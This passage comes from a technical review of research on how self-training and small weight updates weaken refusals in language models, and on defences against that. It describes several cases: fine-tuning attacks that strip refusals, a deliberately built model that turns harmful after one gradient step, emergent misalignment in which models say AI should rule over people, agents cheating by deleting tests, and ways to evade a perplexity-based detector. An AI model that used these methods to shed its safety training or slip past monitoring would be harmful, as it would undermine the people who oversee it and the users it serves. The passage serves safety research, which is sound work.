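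Nothing in the reward favours weaker refusals either, so any weakening would be a side effect. It could arise in the inner loop, which changes the copy that answers the user, and would then last as long as the adapter stays attached. It could also arise in the outer loop, which fine-tunes the model that writes the self-edits, and would then remain in every later copy. SEAL also lacks TTT-Discover's penalty for drifting from the original weights. When the model sets its own learning rate, as in the ARC experiment, it can choose a large update, which lowers the reward only if it lowers the test score. The 4.4% score in Cheong and colleagues' experiment came from a choice of this kind, and the failure was easy to notice because it ruined the ability being tested.

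The published experiments can't show whether SEAL weakens refusals. The experiment on learning facts used a base model, which has had no safety training. The ARC experiment used an instruction-tuned model but tested it only on puzzles.

### Refusals after self-training

The closest evidence is in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which tested models before and after other kinds of self-training. Four of these models had trained with Absolute Zero, a method that uses no outside data. The model invents programming problems and then solves them, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. The model earns rewards for correct solutions and for inventing problems of a useful difficulty.

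The method improved the models' abilities. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model, for example, rose from 54.0% to 72.6% on MATH-500. The table shows how the models' safety changed. The first two score columns give the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a judge model rated safe, and the last gives the percentage of requests for malware that the model refused. Shao and colleagues ran the malware test only on the Coder models.

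| Starting model | HarmBench, before and after | SALAD-Bench, before and after | Malware requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B Base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell. When the team repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the 7-billion-parameter models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. The general declines were moderate, but the Coder models almost stopped refusing requests to write malware, the harmful requests closest to their training tasks.

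Shao and colleagues inspected the training problems and solutions and found harmless, ordinary programming exercises. They then used ordinary fine-tuning to train a fresh copy of the 7-billion-parameter Coder model on all the correctly solved problems from one run. Its safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the original reinforcement learning. This matters for SEAL because it uses ReST-EM, which essentially fine-tunes a model on its own outputs that passed a test. The comparison covers only one run on one model, and the team calls it preliminary.

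Another experiment tested SEAgent, an agent that learns to use a computer by practising increasingly difficult tasks set by a second model. On 140 risky tasks, the share in which it completed the unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Part of this rise may reflect skill, since an agent that gets better at using a computer will complete more actions of every kind. But the agent also began to carry out harmful instructions that it had previously explicitly refused, and to click on phishing sites that it had avoided.

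Shao and colleagues then gave the 7-billion-parameter Base model safety training on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. This raised its HarmBench score only slightly, from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

The main weakness of the Absolute Zero results is that the starting models had little or no safety training, and about a third of their responses on HarmBench were already unsafe. Some of their "safe" responses may have been failed attempts to comply, which would become rarer as the models improved. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, removed most of this doubt by starting from instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They trained these models for 500 steps with Absolute Zero or with EVOL-RL, a method that improves mathematical reasoning on self-generated problems. The share of 520 harmful requests that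 the models refused fell from 96–99% to 70–75%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. So self-training can weaken refusals that ordinary safety training has firmly established, at least in small models.

SEAL differs from these methods in ways that could make it safer. A self-edit in the facts experiment is a list of statements about a passage, which gives the model no practice in following instructions. The inner loop trains only an adapter, then discards it, and the outer loop consists of two rounds of fine-tuning on 50 examples each. Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL make hundreds of lasting updates to the same model. SEAL would be more like them if a provider kept every self-edit, as in the test with 100 passages. In that test, the model forgot most of what it knew about the passages, and there is no obvious reason why refusals would hold up better.

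### Safe answers that lead to unsafe ones

Filtering self-edits for harmful content would not be enough to keep a model safe. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models on their own safe answers, and the models still became unsafe. As in SDPO, the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher's prompt includes a short cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", instead of error messages. The updated student then becomes the teacher for the next step.

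The training prompts were 20 harmful requests, and before training Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B refused or safely answered all of them. Adding the cues to a prompt did not make the original models more compliant. After repeated training with "Excellent" on answers written by the teacher, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other harmful requests. Scores on mathematics and instruction following stayed intact, so a provider who tested only abilities would have missed the rise in compliance. In another version, a simulated user gave friendly feedback and praised the model's refusals, and compliance still reached 64%.

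These are close to worst cases, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the training epoch at which the models were most harmful. Random harmless prompts did not have the effect. Other harmless prompts could produce it, but the team had to search for them with the help of a model that was already misaligned. An ordinary stream of encyclopedia passages would probably contain few such prompts. Still, the result shows that damage can build up over many rounds even when neither the prompts nor the answers look harmful.

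Checking the content of each self-edit would therefore miss this kind of change, but testing the updated model could catch it. SCoL's reward could include such a test. Its penalty already covers earlier passages, and if it also covered harmful requests that the model used to refuse, an update that weakened those refusals would earn less reward. Each candidate update would then take longer to score, and dispositions that the requests don't test, such as honesty, would remain unprotected.

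## How a small update can weaken refusals

Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL weakened refusals over hundreds of lasting updates. Test-time training often takes ten gradient steps or fewer and then discards the changes, so it might not weaken refusals. Antonelli and colleagues tested this most directly. In one of their conditions, the user types a harmful request without trying to trick the model. The model takes a few gradient steps on next-token loss over the words of that request and then answers.

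### A few steps on one request

The team tried one, two, five and ten steps on each of the 50 requests. These are the any-of-ten rates with LoRA, in per cent:

| Model | Before | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
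| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

The reported rise from 4% to 17% uses each model's highest rate, whichever number of steps produced it. A provider must choose the number of steps in advance, and the average at any fixed number is lower, ranging from 13% after one step to 6% after ten. Taking the highest of four results also inflates the figure by chance. If the updates had no effect and each request had a 4% chance of success, the highest of four independent tests on 50 requests would still average about 7%.

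The rise for Llama 3 70B is two extra requests and could easily be noise. Qwen2.5 7B went from one request to 19 after a single step, which is far too large a rise to be chance. The effect seems real in four of the seven models, but the number of steps that weakens refusals most differs between them.

Full fine-tuning, run only on the five smaller models, had similarly uneven effects. Llama 3 8B rose from 2% to 24% after two steps and was still at 22% after ten. Qwen2.5 7B reached 36% after one step and fell to 6% by the fifth. Gemma 7B, which had become slightly safer with LoRA, rose from 10% to 18% after one step.

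Two other sets of requests support the main finding. On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, the LoRA average rose from 5% to 20% after one step. On 48 especially dangerous tasks, mostly about weapons and drugs, Qwen3 8B rose from 19% to 85% after one step, then fell to 0% after five.

The two largest models' rates barely changed. Their size may protect them, but the team reused settings from the smaller models and acknowledges that tuning new ones might make the updates more harmful. The choice of settings may also explain the results of a test through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, where Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-120b scored 0% after both five and ten steps. When the team trained Qwen3 8B on its own machines, the model's rate was only 2% at those step counts. The rate was high after one step, but the paper gives no one-step figures for Tinker.

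The experiment doesn't show whether any small update weakens refusals or only an update on the harmful request itself. The team could have tested this by training a model on a harmless text, such as a contract, and then giving it a harmful request, but didn't.

### Nonsense that a judge takes for harm

Several gradient steps on one short text can make a model overfit. It may write an agreeable opening line and stop, repeat one sentence until it reaches the length limit, or string together words from the request. These answers wouldn't help anyone cause harm, but a language model acting as judge can still rate them as harmful because they begin as if the model had agreed and contain the expected keywords. Antonelli and colleagues' judge made this error even though its instructions defined an agreeable opening without harmful details as safe.

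To measure the problem, the team added 50 garbled answers from its own experiments to 300 human-labelled ones. The judge wrongly classified all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. The paper describes this as overestimating compliance by up to 13 points, but that number depends on how many garbled answers the team added. With 100 equally misleading ones, accuracy would have been about 68%.

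The any-of-ten rate makes such errors worse. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in a hundred, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten answers is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or almost 10%. Because garbling mostly appears after training, the false alarms would look like an effect of training.

The team therefore added a second check, which tests only whether an answer is coherent and has real content. Simple rules for repetition and echoing caught 45 of the 50 garbled answers. A language model caught all 50 but also rejected some real answers that the dataset had cut off mid-sentence. The team fixed this by instructing the model to ignore the cutoffs, and overall accuracy was then 92.3%. All the compliance rates above count an answer as harmful only if it passes the coherence check and the judge labels it harmful.

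This correction counts garbled answers as safe, so the low rates after five or ten steps may partly reflect a loss of usable answers rather than a return to refusing. The results for Llama 3 8B give some support for this. After ten steps, its harmful any-of-ten rate had returned to 2%, but it refused only 17% of harmless requests from JailbreakBench, compared with 30% before training.

When an adversary chooses the training data, a few steps remove refusals almost entirely, even in the largest models. On their project page, Antonelli and colleagues write that a few steps are enough to "strip safety alignment". This summary fits the adversarial case but overstates the effect of training on a plain request.

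### Refusals that depend on the first few words

One explanation for why so few steps can weaken refusals is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that Llama-2 7B Chat began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

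Their key experiment used models without safety training. Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers began its response with a few words of refusal and let it continue, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. Base models are trained on web pages that include many refusals, and can finish one that has already been started. Safety training could therefore appear to work by changing only the opening of a response. The researchers also compared the base and chat models' predictions token by token on harmful answers, and found that they differed most in the first few tokens.

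A small calculation shows why this would make refusals fragile. Suppose a model's first token is either "I", which leads to a refusal, or "Sure", which always leads to compliance. "Sure" has a probability of 1%, so the logit of "I" is higher by $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$. An update that narrows this gap by 3 raises the probability of "Sure" to 17%, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds rises from 10% to 84%. If the model could switch to refusing at five later points, each time with a probability of one half, only about 0.5% of its answers would be harmful after the same update.

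*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains how training could produce this pattern. As in the Canberra example, the gradient is small when the model already gives the right token a high probability. Once a refusal has begun, the base model predicts most of the rest fairly well, so the later tokens contribute little to the update. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the gradient of its predictions is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. In their measurements, the probabilities levelled off around 0.5 instead of approaching 1, so the proof describes an idealised case.

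Qi and colleagues also ran tests with harmless fine-tuning. The table shows harmful compliance rates in per cent.

| Training data | Llama-2 7B Chat | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 | 2.0 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 2.8 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 |

With a much heavier penalty on changes to the first five tokens of its answers than on later changes, Llama-2 gave harmful answers only 3.2% of the time after training on summaries. This is good evidence that the openings of answers matter for Llama-2. Gemma's refusals hardly changed with ordinary training, so shallow alignment doesn't always make refusals collapse.

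Later studies also suggest that the depth depends on how a developer trains the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and found that the model suppressed harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal states can still distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones far into the text, most clearly at marker tokens that the researchers inserted. Ordinary generation may make little use of this information.

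Shallow alignment only partly explains Antonelli and colleagues' plain-request result. Qi and colleagues trained on answers, so their gradient steps acted directly on how answers begin. A model that trains only on a request gets no example of an answer. The theory can explain why a small shift in an answer's opening is enough to cause harm, but not why learning to predict the request would shift that opening.

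### A direction that carries refusal

A second explanation concerns the network's internal state. As a transformer processes a token, each layer adds to a vector called the hidden state. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. They repeated this at many layers and token positions and kept the difference, $r$, that controlled refusals best.

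They then removed this direction from every hidden state $x$ while the model was answering. If $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one, the operation is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

For example, if $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (3, 2)$, the part of $x$ along $\hat{r}$ has length 3.4. Removing it leaves $(0.96, -0.72)$, the part at a right angle to $\hat{r}$, which is unchanged.

In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made the models comply with most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when Gemma 7B was asked for three health benefits of yoga with the direction added, it replied that the information could be dangerous. These results show that the direction affects refusals rather than just correlating with them.

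Instructions outside the weights still reduced compliance in some models. Without the refusal direction, Llama-2 7B complied with 80% of the requests in one benchmark, but with only 23% when it had its usual system prompt. The system prompt made almost no difference for Qwen 7B.

The same intervention works as a permanent change to the weights, and the change to each matrix has rank one. LoRA adapters commonly have ranks from 8 to 128, so they can represent this change in the matrices they cover, but training won't necessarily produce it. In a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given one is typically only about 1/64 in magnitude. A small update that weakens refusals therefore probably does so because of its training data rather than by chance.

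*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) provides some evidence of such a push. It tracked the refusal direction in three models during ordinary instruction tuning. The direction drifted in all three, with the most drift early in training. The paper only suggests that this drift weakens refusals, and a direction could rotate without losing its function.

Other researchers dispute that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. If these directions are separate, the hidden state may still represent a request as harmful when the model complies.

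In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe, incomplete and impossible requests. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (identical directions would score 1). Yet adding any of them made the models refuse more, to nearly the same extent, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined 30–50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

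Changing one direction can still switch off most safety refusals, as Arditi and colleagues found, although refusal has more structure than the single direction in their title. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) lists other evidence that safety behavior is concentrated in small parts of a model. One study it cites traced this behavior in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and another found that a single neuron was enough to bypass it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence on refusal directions and shallow alignment covers only the models tested.

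### What changes after 100 harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues combine these two explanations in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, about as many as the ARC method creates for one puzzle. Compliance with harmful requests rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

Guo and colleagues trained on examples whose gradients conflict strongly with safety, examples whose gradients conflict weakly, and examples chosen at random. All three sets did comparable damage, although earlier work had attributed the damage to a few unusual examples with conflicting gradients. A provider therefore couldn't prevent it just by filtering out the worst examples.

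To see what had changed, the team translated the hidden state after each layer into token predictions. In the safe model, the signal for refusal tokens grew through the later layers and became stronger than the signal for compliance. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew, but the compliance signal rose earlier and stayed stronger. The researchers then copied hidden states from one model into the other, one layer at a time, and found that the final layer most affected whether the model refused. Starting the answer with a refusal phrase halved the compliance rate without changing any weights, much as in Qi and colleagues' experiment with base models. These results suggest that the fine-tuned model still had the ability to refuse.

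Guo and colleagues also argue that the fine-tuning makes refusals more sensitive to further weight changes. They measure sensitivity with the Fisher matrix,

$$F = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is one of $N$ harmful requests. The largest eigenvalue of $F$ shows how strongly the probability of refusal reacts along the most sensitive direction. In one matrix of the last layer, this value grew 11.2 times after fine-tuning. The equivalent value for science questions grew only 1.2 times.

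This part of the argument is weaker, because the sensitivity may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. In the Canberra example, the gradient was the probability minus one. By the same formula, the gradient has size 0.01 when a model refuses with a probability of 0.99, and 0.5 when the probability is 0.5. The squared gradient becomes 2,500 times as large just because the model is less likely to refuse. The experiment that copied hidden states is better evidence that the last layers matter.

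If they do, the location is a concern for two of the designs that learn while reading. The matrix is $W_{\text{down}}$, the same type that In-Place TTT rewrites in selected layers, and TTT-E2E updates the MLPs in the last quarter of its blocks. Neither design trains on the kind of data Guo and colleagues used, so the overlap is a reason to test them, not evidence that they fail. LoRA reduced the early damage in Guo and colleagues' experiments, but it protected less well as the amount of training data grew.

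### Narrow training with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behavior changes how a model acts in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user. The model then gave dangerous advice or said that AI should rule over people in about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a class. The flawed code was the same, so the model must have learned something about the intention behind it.

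*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the effect is broad but finds that it varies a lot between questions. Part of this variation could be predicted from the original model's hidden states on each question, before the narrow training started. The training also moved the hidden states for training prompts and for unrelated questions in partly the same directions, which could explain why training on code affects answers about politics. Changing the learning schedule didn't keep the model better aligned without also making it learn the narrow task less well.

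Emergent misalignment poorly explains what happened after a few training steps on a plain request. Betley and colleagues trained on thousands of examples of an assistant behaving badly, whereas a request shows only what a user wants. Emergent misalignment is a greater danger for methods that train on a model's own work. If a model rewarded for passing programming tests learned to cheat on them, each successful cheat would become training data, and the model might start to behave badly outside programming too. Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that training even on safe answers can lead to broad changes over enough rounds.

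### Two models that no question can tell apart

All of these experiments test whether an update damages a model that initially passes safety tests. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) examine how much those initial tests can reveal about a model that will later change. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, they prove that two models can give identical answers to every possible question and still behave very differently after one gradient step.

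Let $O$ be a set of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input $x$ and an output $y$. A model $f_\theta$ is aligned in the static sense if $f_\theta(x) \neq y$ for every pair in $O$. It is robust to update data $V$ if the updated model

$$f_{\theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta; V)}$$

also avoids every forbidden pair, for any step size $\alpha \geq 0$. The theorem says that static alignment doesn't imply robustness. It also says that no black-box test, which sees only inputs and outputs, can certify robustness, even with unlimited questions.

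A model with two weights can illustrate the idea behind the proof. It multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. Model A has $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, and model B has $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both return every input unchanged, so nobody can tell them apart by querying them. Both then take one gradient step on the same example, which has input 1 and target 2. The step size is 0.1, and the loss is half the squared error. Each weight's gradient depends on the other weight, so the same step changes the two models differently. Model A's weights both become 1.1, and it now returns 1.21 for the input 1. Model B's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, and it returns about 11. If 11 stands for a harmful answer, one update on a harmless example was enough to make model B give it.

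With larger matrices, Bakman and colleagues can choose the hidden rescaling so that the step produces a specific forbidden output for a specific input. In simplified form, the proof makes these assumptions:

- A neural network that avoids the forbidden outputs exists, and a simpler network can approximate it.
- The update changes only two linear layers at the end of that network, using squared error.
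- The model makes some error on the update data, so the gradient isn't zero.
- The internal representations of the update data and the forbidden input are neither completely unrelated nor exactly aligned.

These conditions are mild for a theorem, but the theorem proves only that a model like B can exist, not how often ordinary training produces one. Its definition of robustness is also very demanding, since it includes step sizes far larger than any provider would use. The theorem covers only tests run before the update. In this example, someone who updated the model and asked the question again would see the difference.

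The team deliberately built fragile language models to show that the problem can occur in them. The training rewarded a model for behaving well before a single training step on 32 harmless instructions from the public Alpaca collection, and for behaving badly after it. The team trained separate models for refusals and for honesty. The table compares the fragile versions of Llama 3.2 3B with the ordinary model, after one step on different harmless data. Safe answers are responses that a judge rated safe when the request was harmful. All figures are percentages.

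| Data for the one step | Safe answers, ordinary | Safe answers, fragile | Trivia accuracy, ordinary | Trivia accuracy, fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5 | 95.4 | 58.8 | 54.9 |
| The same 32 instructions | 97.3 | 8.5 | 58.2 | 6.2 |
| Other Alpaca instructions | 97.3 | 9.4 | 57.8 | 8.1 |
| Instructions from Dolly, another collection | 98.7 | 22.3 | 57.5 | 52.6 |
| School mathematics | 97.5 | 92.3 | 57.8 | 54.9 |

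Before the update, the fragile models looked almost as good as the ordinary one. The trigger also worked with instructions that weren't in the training data, but it barely worked with mathematics problems. With a step size ten times smaller, the team couldn't build a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterwards.

One step on harmless data left the ordinary model's refusals essentially intact, which suggests that a gradient step isn't dangerous in itself. Mistral 7B was less stable. Its share of safe answers fell from 85.2% to 78.6% after one step on mathematics. Bakman and colleagues say it is still open whether extreme fragility ever arises unless someone builds it in. For now, the threat is most realistic for a company that downloads a model from an untrusted supplier and then trains it during use.

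### From refusals to honesty and goals

Refusals are easy to measure because a single answer usually shows whether the model refused. The features that make them easy to recognise may also make them unusually fragile. A refusal has a stock opening, and one direction in the hidden states can largely control it. A theory based on the first few tokens explains little about honesty, because a false statement can begin with the same words as a true one.

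Joad and colleagues' results suggest that safety refusals and honesty are at least partly separate. When they removed the safety direction, models partly kept the honest behavior of saying that a question lacks necessary information. An update that weakens safety refusals might therefore leave a model's admissions of ignorance partly intact. But the experiment changed hidden states without training the models, so it can't show which behavior a weight update would damage first.

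Bakman and colleagues' study is the only one here that directly measures honesty after a single harmless step. An update can trigger dishonest answers in their fragile models, which were built for that purpose. In the ordinary Llama model, trivia accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points, but accuracy is an imperfect measure of honesty. A model can be wrong without being deceptive, and it can mislead a user about its own work while answering every trivia question correctly.

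Emergent misalignment is a reason not to rely on refusals to detect every kind of safety failure. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model refused far more harmful requests than models trained to accept them. It could have done fairly well on a refusal test while generating statements for other users that AI should rule over people.

Goals are even harder to test because they show up in a series of choices, not in one reply. An agent might refuse every openly harmful request and still delete a failing test to finish its task sooner. To find out whether a small update makes such cheating more likely, researchers would have to give the agent the same long tasks before and after the update, with chances to cheat that it could reasonably expect to go unnoticed. None of these studies did this.

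## Limiting, testing and undoing updates

Bakman and colleagues proved that safety tests before release can't guarantee how a model behaves after its weights change. A provider that allows updates therefore has to restrict them, test the updated model or undo the change. Each safeguard has gaps, so a provider would probably need several.

### Choosing the parameters and the data

The simplest restriction is to let an update change only a LoRA adapter or a set of fast weights. The provider can then always return to the tested slow weights, but this does not ensure that the model answers safely while the update is in use. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-8 adapter for a Llama 2 model on 5,000 harmless school mathematics problems. With the adapter attached, the model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests.

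A provider can also filter the training data. In the attacks that Antonelli and colleagues tested, each training example paired a harmful request with only the first 10 to 20 tokens of a compliant answer, so a filter that looks for dangerous details in the answers would find none. A single example substantially weakened refusals in most settings, and examples of one kind of harm also weakened refusals of other kinds. A filter would therefore have to catch almost every harmful example in every category. Even then it would let harmless data through, and Guo and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples can do great damage.

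### Mixing refusals into the training data

Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting and use remedies from research on that problem. They first trained the Llama 2 base model for safety on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. They then trained it on the mathematics problems, and in some runs they replaced 10% of these with harmful requests and answers.

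Their most reliable method, dark experience replay, keeps a small store of harmful requests together with the logits $z$ that the safety-trained model produced for them. During the update, the model trains on the user's data and also on reproducing those logits:

$$L = L_{\text{user}} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ are the current model's logits for a stored request $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old predictions count. The table compares this method with ordinary training and three other remedies. The first two score columns give harmful compliance rates, and all figures are percentages.

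| Method | How it protects refusals | Harmless data | 10% harmful data | Mathematics score, harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No protection | 66.0 | 76.7 | 24.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to weights that matter for refusals | 44.8 | – | 23.8 |
| Learning without forgetting | Penalises changes to the last hidden state on the user's data | 2.7 | 2.7 | 20.4 |
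| A-GEM | Removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with stored refusals | 0.9 | 16.6 | 22.6 |
| Dark experience replay | Trains on stored refusals | 0.5 | 2.3 | 22.0 |

A-GEM compares the gradient on the user's data with the gradient on stored refusals. If the user gradient is $(1, -2)$ and the refusal gradient is $(0, 1)$, a step against the user gradient would make the refusals less likely. A-GEM removes the conflicting part and steps against $(1, 0)$ instead. This works well until the user's data directly contradict the refusals. Learning without forgetting needs no stored refusals, but the model's compliance rate jumped to 55.6% when the share of harmful data rose to 20%. With replay, the compliance rate was 4.8% when the share was 30%.

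Replay also needs few examples. The store held 250, 5% as many as in the user's data, and reducing it to 50 raised compliance only from 2.3% to 3.5% in the runs with 10% harmful data. However, replay slightly lowers the mathematics score and leads to more unnecessary refusals. In the same runs, the replay model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training.

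These results may not carry over directly to test-time training, because the model's own safety training was fairly light and the updates ran for thousands of steps. For the ARC puzzle with 126 practice items, 5% would be about six refusals. Nobody seems to have tested whether so few would protect a model during such a short update.

### A box of safe weights

Replay makes a refusal more likely to survive but doesn't guarantee it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region of weights in which every possible model meets a requirement. If $\phi$ measures how badly a model does on an example, such as whether it gives the wrong label, a region $T$ is safe when

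$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \text{ in } T$$

where $\delta$ is the highest acceptable error. In practice the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. After each update, the software moves any weight outside its limits back to the nearest one.

Suppose a hate-speech classifier with two weights calculates the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and labels a comment hateful if the score is positive. The weights are 0.5 and 0.4, and a hateful comment has the inputs 1 and 2, so its score is 1.3. If each weight may move by up to 0.2, the lowest possible score is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.7$, so every model in this box of allowed weights labels the comment correctly. If each may move by up to 0.5, the lowest score is −0.2, so some models in the larger box mislabel the comment. The method searches for the largest box that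 still keeps enough of the test examples correctly labelled. If the smaller box is used and an update would set the weights to 0.6 and −0.3, the software changes them to 0.6 and 0.2.

The certificate doesn't depend on the training data or the algorithm, so it covers data chosen by an attacker. It holds after any number of updates, because every version stays in the same box. For lasting memories, this would be a much stronger guarantee than any test of a single version.

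It applies only to inputs like the test examples, however, and a finite test set adds uncertainty. With $N$ random examples and a confidence of $1 - \beta$, the worst measured error in the box has to stay below

$$\delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To certify by this formula that a model fulfils fewer than 1% of harmful requests, a provider would need to test about 15,000 requests, even if no model in the box fulfilled any of them. The certificate would still not cover a new style of attack.

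The method is also far from covering a whole language model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers for handwritten digits. For photographs, they updated only the last layer of ResNet18, a standard image classifier. For text, they trained a single linear layer to classify hate speech or sentiment, using fixed representations from models such as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, so none of the certificates covers a model that writes text.

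Depth is the main obstacle. In a chain of ten layers that each multiply the signal by a number between 0.9 and 1.1, the output can range from 0.35 to 2.59 times the input. The efficient method for calculating these ranges also overestimates them more as networks get deeper and wider. To keep the certificate valid, the box can then allow almost no change to the early layers, which leaves little room to learn. Even in the digits network, a box computed without information about the next task allowed only 20% accuracy on it. Accuracy rose to 73% when the team used examples from that task to choose the box, but a provider rarely has such examples before a user's request arrives.

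### Comparing the model before and after

Testing an updated model requires no certificate. Antonelli and colleagues propose a quick test based on perplexity. An update that removes refusals should make harmful answers less surprising to the model. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions $q_i$, each with the beginning of a harmful answer $t_i$, and measures how far the perplexity of each answer falls:

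$$D_i = \text{PPL}_{\theta}(t_i \mid q_i) - \text{PPL}_{\theta'}(t_i \mid q_i), \qquad d = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D}$$

$\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the update, $\bar{D}$ is the average fall, and $s_D$ is its standard deviation. The provider flags the update if $d$ exceeds a threshold set for that model.

For example, if the perplexity of three answers falls by 6, 4 and 2, the average fall is 4, the standard deviation is 2, and $d$ is 2. If one falls by 6, one rises by 4 and one falls by 1, $d$ is 0.2. The thresholds in the experiment were between 0.56 and 0.91, so the detector would flag the first update and pass the second. The provider doesn't need to see the user's training data. Antonelli and colleagues also track perplexity on 100 mathematics questions paired with the original model's answers, to see how much the update changes harmless predictions.

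On four models with up to 8 billion parameters, the detector caught every harmful update and raised false alarms on at most 2% of harmless ones. The test used only 49 harmful and 50 harmless updates per model, so 2% is a single false alarm. A detector that misses one harmful update in fifty would still have a 37% chance of catching all 49 on a given model.

All the harmful updates in this test came from an attacker who supplied five examples and didn't try to hide. The test didn't cover the weaker damage from training on a plain request or the gradual damage from many harmless updates. Antonelli and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows or guesses the private questions could likely evade the detector. An attacker could also substitute public questions and add a penalty that keeps the model's perplexity on them from changing. The experiment took its "private" questions from JailbreakBench,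 a public collection, so a real provider would have to write its own.

Providers should also compare more than refusals. Bakman and colleagues built models that had apparently forgotten facts about fictitious authors but could recall them after one harmless gradient step. A provider that has removed private information from a model should check after an update that the information hasn't returned.

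### Repairing an unsafe adapter

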